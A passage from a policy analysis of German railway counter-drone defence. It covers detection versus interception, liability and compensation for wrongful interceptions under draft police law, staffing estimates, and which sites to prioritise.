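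These objections apply much more strongly to interception than to detection. A company radar that passes its data to the police harms almost nobody when it is wrong, if an alarm only leads to a check. The radar also helps the police find the pilot. Paul Strobel, a spokesman for the drone maker Quantum Systems, told Mint that this may be better than physically intercepting a drone over a crowded stadium or a nuclear plant. His company is developing an interceptor, so he wasn't simply promoting its products. Germany could give operators a clear right to detect drones without deciding who may shoot at them.

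The draft Federal Police Act contains a possible compromise on interception. The Federal Police can appoint suitable people as auxiliary officers for certain tasks, including averting dangers on railway premises. Trained railway staff might operate an interceptor under police command, much as Ukraine's company teams work under the Air Force. It is uncertain whether this provision covers weapons, and parliament should decide that explicitly.

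### Who answers for a wrongful interception

Suppose software mistakes a hobby drone for an attacker, a federal officer approves the interception, and the netted drone falls on a passenger. The Federal Republic would have to compensate the passenger, either as an uninvolved third party or because the measure was unlawful. Under the draft's compensation rules, the passenger would not have to prove that the officer was careless or find the fault in the software. For injuries, compensation covers pain and suffering as well as financial loss.

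The drone's owner could also claim compensation if the interception was unlawful. German police law judges a danger by what a reasonable officer could have known at the time, so an interception can be lawful even if the drone proves harmless. The quality of the alarm and of the officer's check would therefore matter. An owner who had flown illegally over a station might receive less, or nothing.

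Deutsche Bahn might recover little for the delays. The draft normally excludes compensation for lost profit beyond ordinary earnings, and a court must consider whether the measure was meant to protect the claimant.

After paying, the Federal Republic can sometimes reclaim the money:

- **From the pilot:** It can do so if the pilot was responsible for the danger, but not for compensation that it owed because the police acted unlawfully.
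- **From a state:** If a state officer acted on railway premises and the fault lay only in how they carried out the measure, the state may have to repay it.
- **From the officer:** The constitution allows this only for intent or gross negligence. Approving a plausible recommendation within six seconds would rarely count.
- **From the manufacturer:** This would depend on the purchase contract and on proof of a defect.

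The injured passenger might also sue the manufacturer under product liability law, but would have to show that the system was defective. A wrong classification isn't necessarily a defect, because every detector makes mistakes. The manufacturer could argue that it had disclosed the error rate and that the police chose the threshold.

The victim would therefore probably be compensated, but the cause might never be established. The police should have to keep the sensor data, the software version, the alarm, and a record of what the officer decided and when. They should also publish the number of mistaken interceptions, which would extend the rule that they must record false face matches.

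Other defenders would face different rules. If the armed forces made a mistake, victims would have to rely on general state liability law, because the amendment to the Aviation Security Act adds no compensation scheme for such cases. If Deutsche Bahn ran the interceptor without police authority, the company itself could be liable and its staff might face criminal charges. Full automation would not remove this responsibility, since someone would still have chosen the system, set its threshold and switched it on.

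### Forty sites or 34,000 kilometres

Germany planned a federal counter-drone unit of 130 officers for the whole country, according to Militarnyi's *Germany Authorizes Military to Shoot Down Unidentified Drones*. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five people, allowing for shifts, holidays and illness, so a three-person team needs about 15 officers. The unit could therefore staff about eight teams continuously, and those teams would have to cover airports and other sites as well as railways.

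| | 40 railway sites | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Teams, if each covers 10 km of line | 40 | 3,400 |
| Officers needed | 600 | 51,000 |
| False alarms a day, at one per team | 40 | 3,400 |
| Time spent on three-minute checks each day | 2 hours | 170 hours |

Guarding the whole network would take roughly as many people as the entire Federal Police employs, which supports Pertsovskyi's view that nobody can fully protect tens of thousands of kilometres of line. But checking the alarms would take only 170 hours of work a day, which seven people on duty at a time could handle from a central control room. Detection could therefore cover far more of the railway than interception, though the sensors would still be expensive.

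Mobile teams can't fill the gap because a team 100 km away needs about an hour to arrive by road, and most small camera drones have run out of battery by then. The Federal Criminal Police Office counted about 1,300 suspicious drone flights in 2025, according to Deutschlandfunk (2026), or fewer than four a day across Germany. Police have to place the teams before they know where the next flight will be.

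The best sites to guard are those where damage would last longest or hurt the most people, and where defenders can bring a drone down safely.

| Site | Reason to guard it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Large river bridge | Repairs may take months, and detours may be long | Often remote, so police arrive late |
| Major junction | One strike can block several lines | Jamming may affect many trains |
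| Main station | Many people are in one place | Anything brought down may land on them |
| Open line | Trains are exposed | Far too long to guard, though damaged rails are usually quick to replace |

Bridges are probably the best places for interceptors, because few people stand underneath and the site doesn't move. At stations, detection and a plan for clearing the platforms take priority, and any interception should happen over open ground outside.

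An attacker can respond by choosing an unguarded target, but the defence can still reduce the damage. If a strike would close a bridge for 180 days and an ordinary stretch of line for one day, driving the attacker from the bridge to the open line shortens the closure by more than 99%. The defence achieves very little, however, if the attacker wants to kill passengers and can hit a moving train instead.

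For the rest of the network, Deutsche Bahn could rehearse stopping trains, as Estonia has done, and keep repair crews and spare parts near important lines. These measures would also help after sabotage on the ground, which already damages its tracks and buildings.
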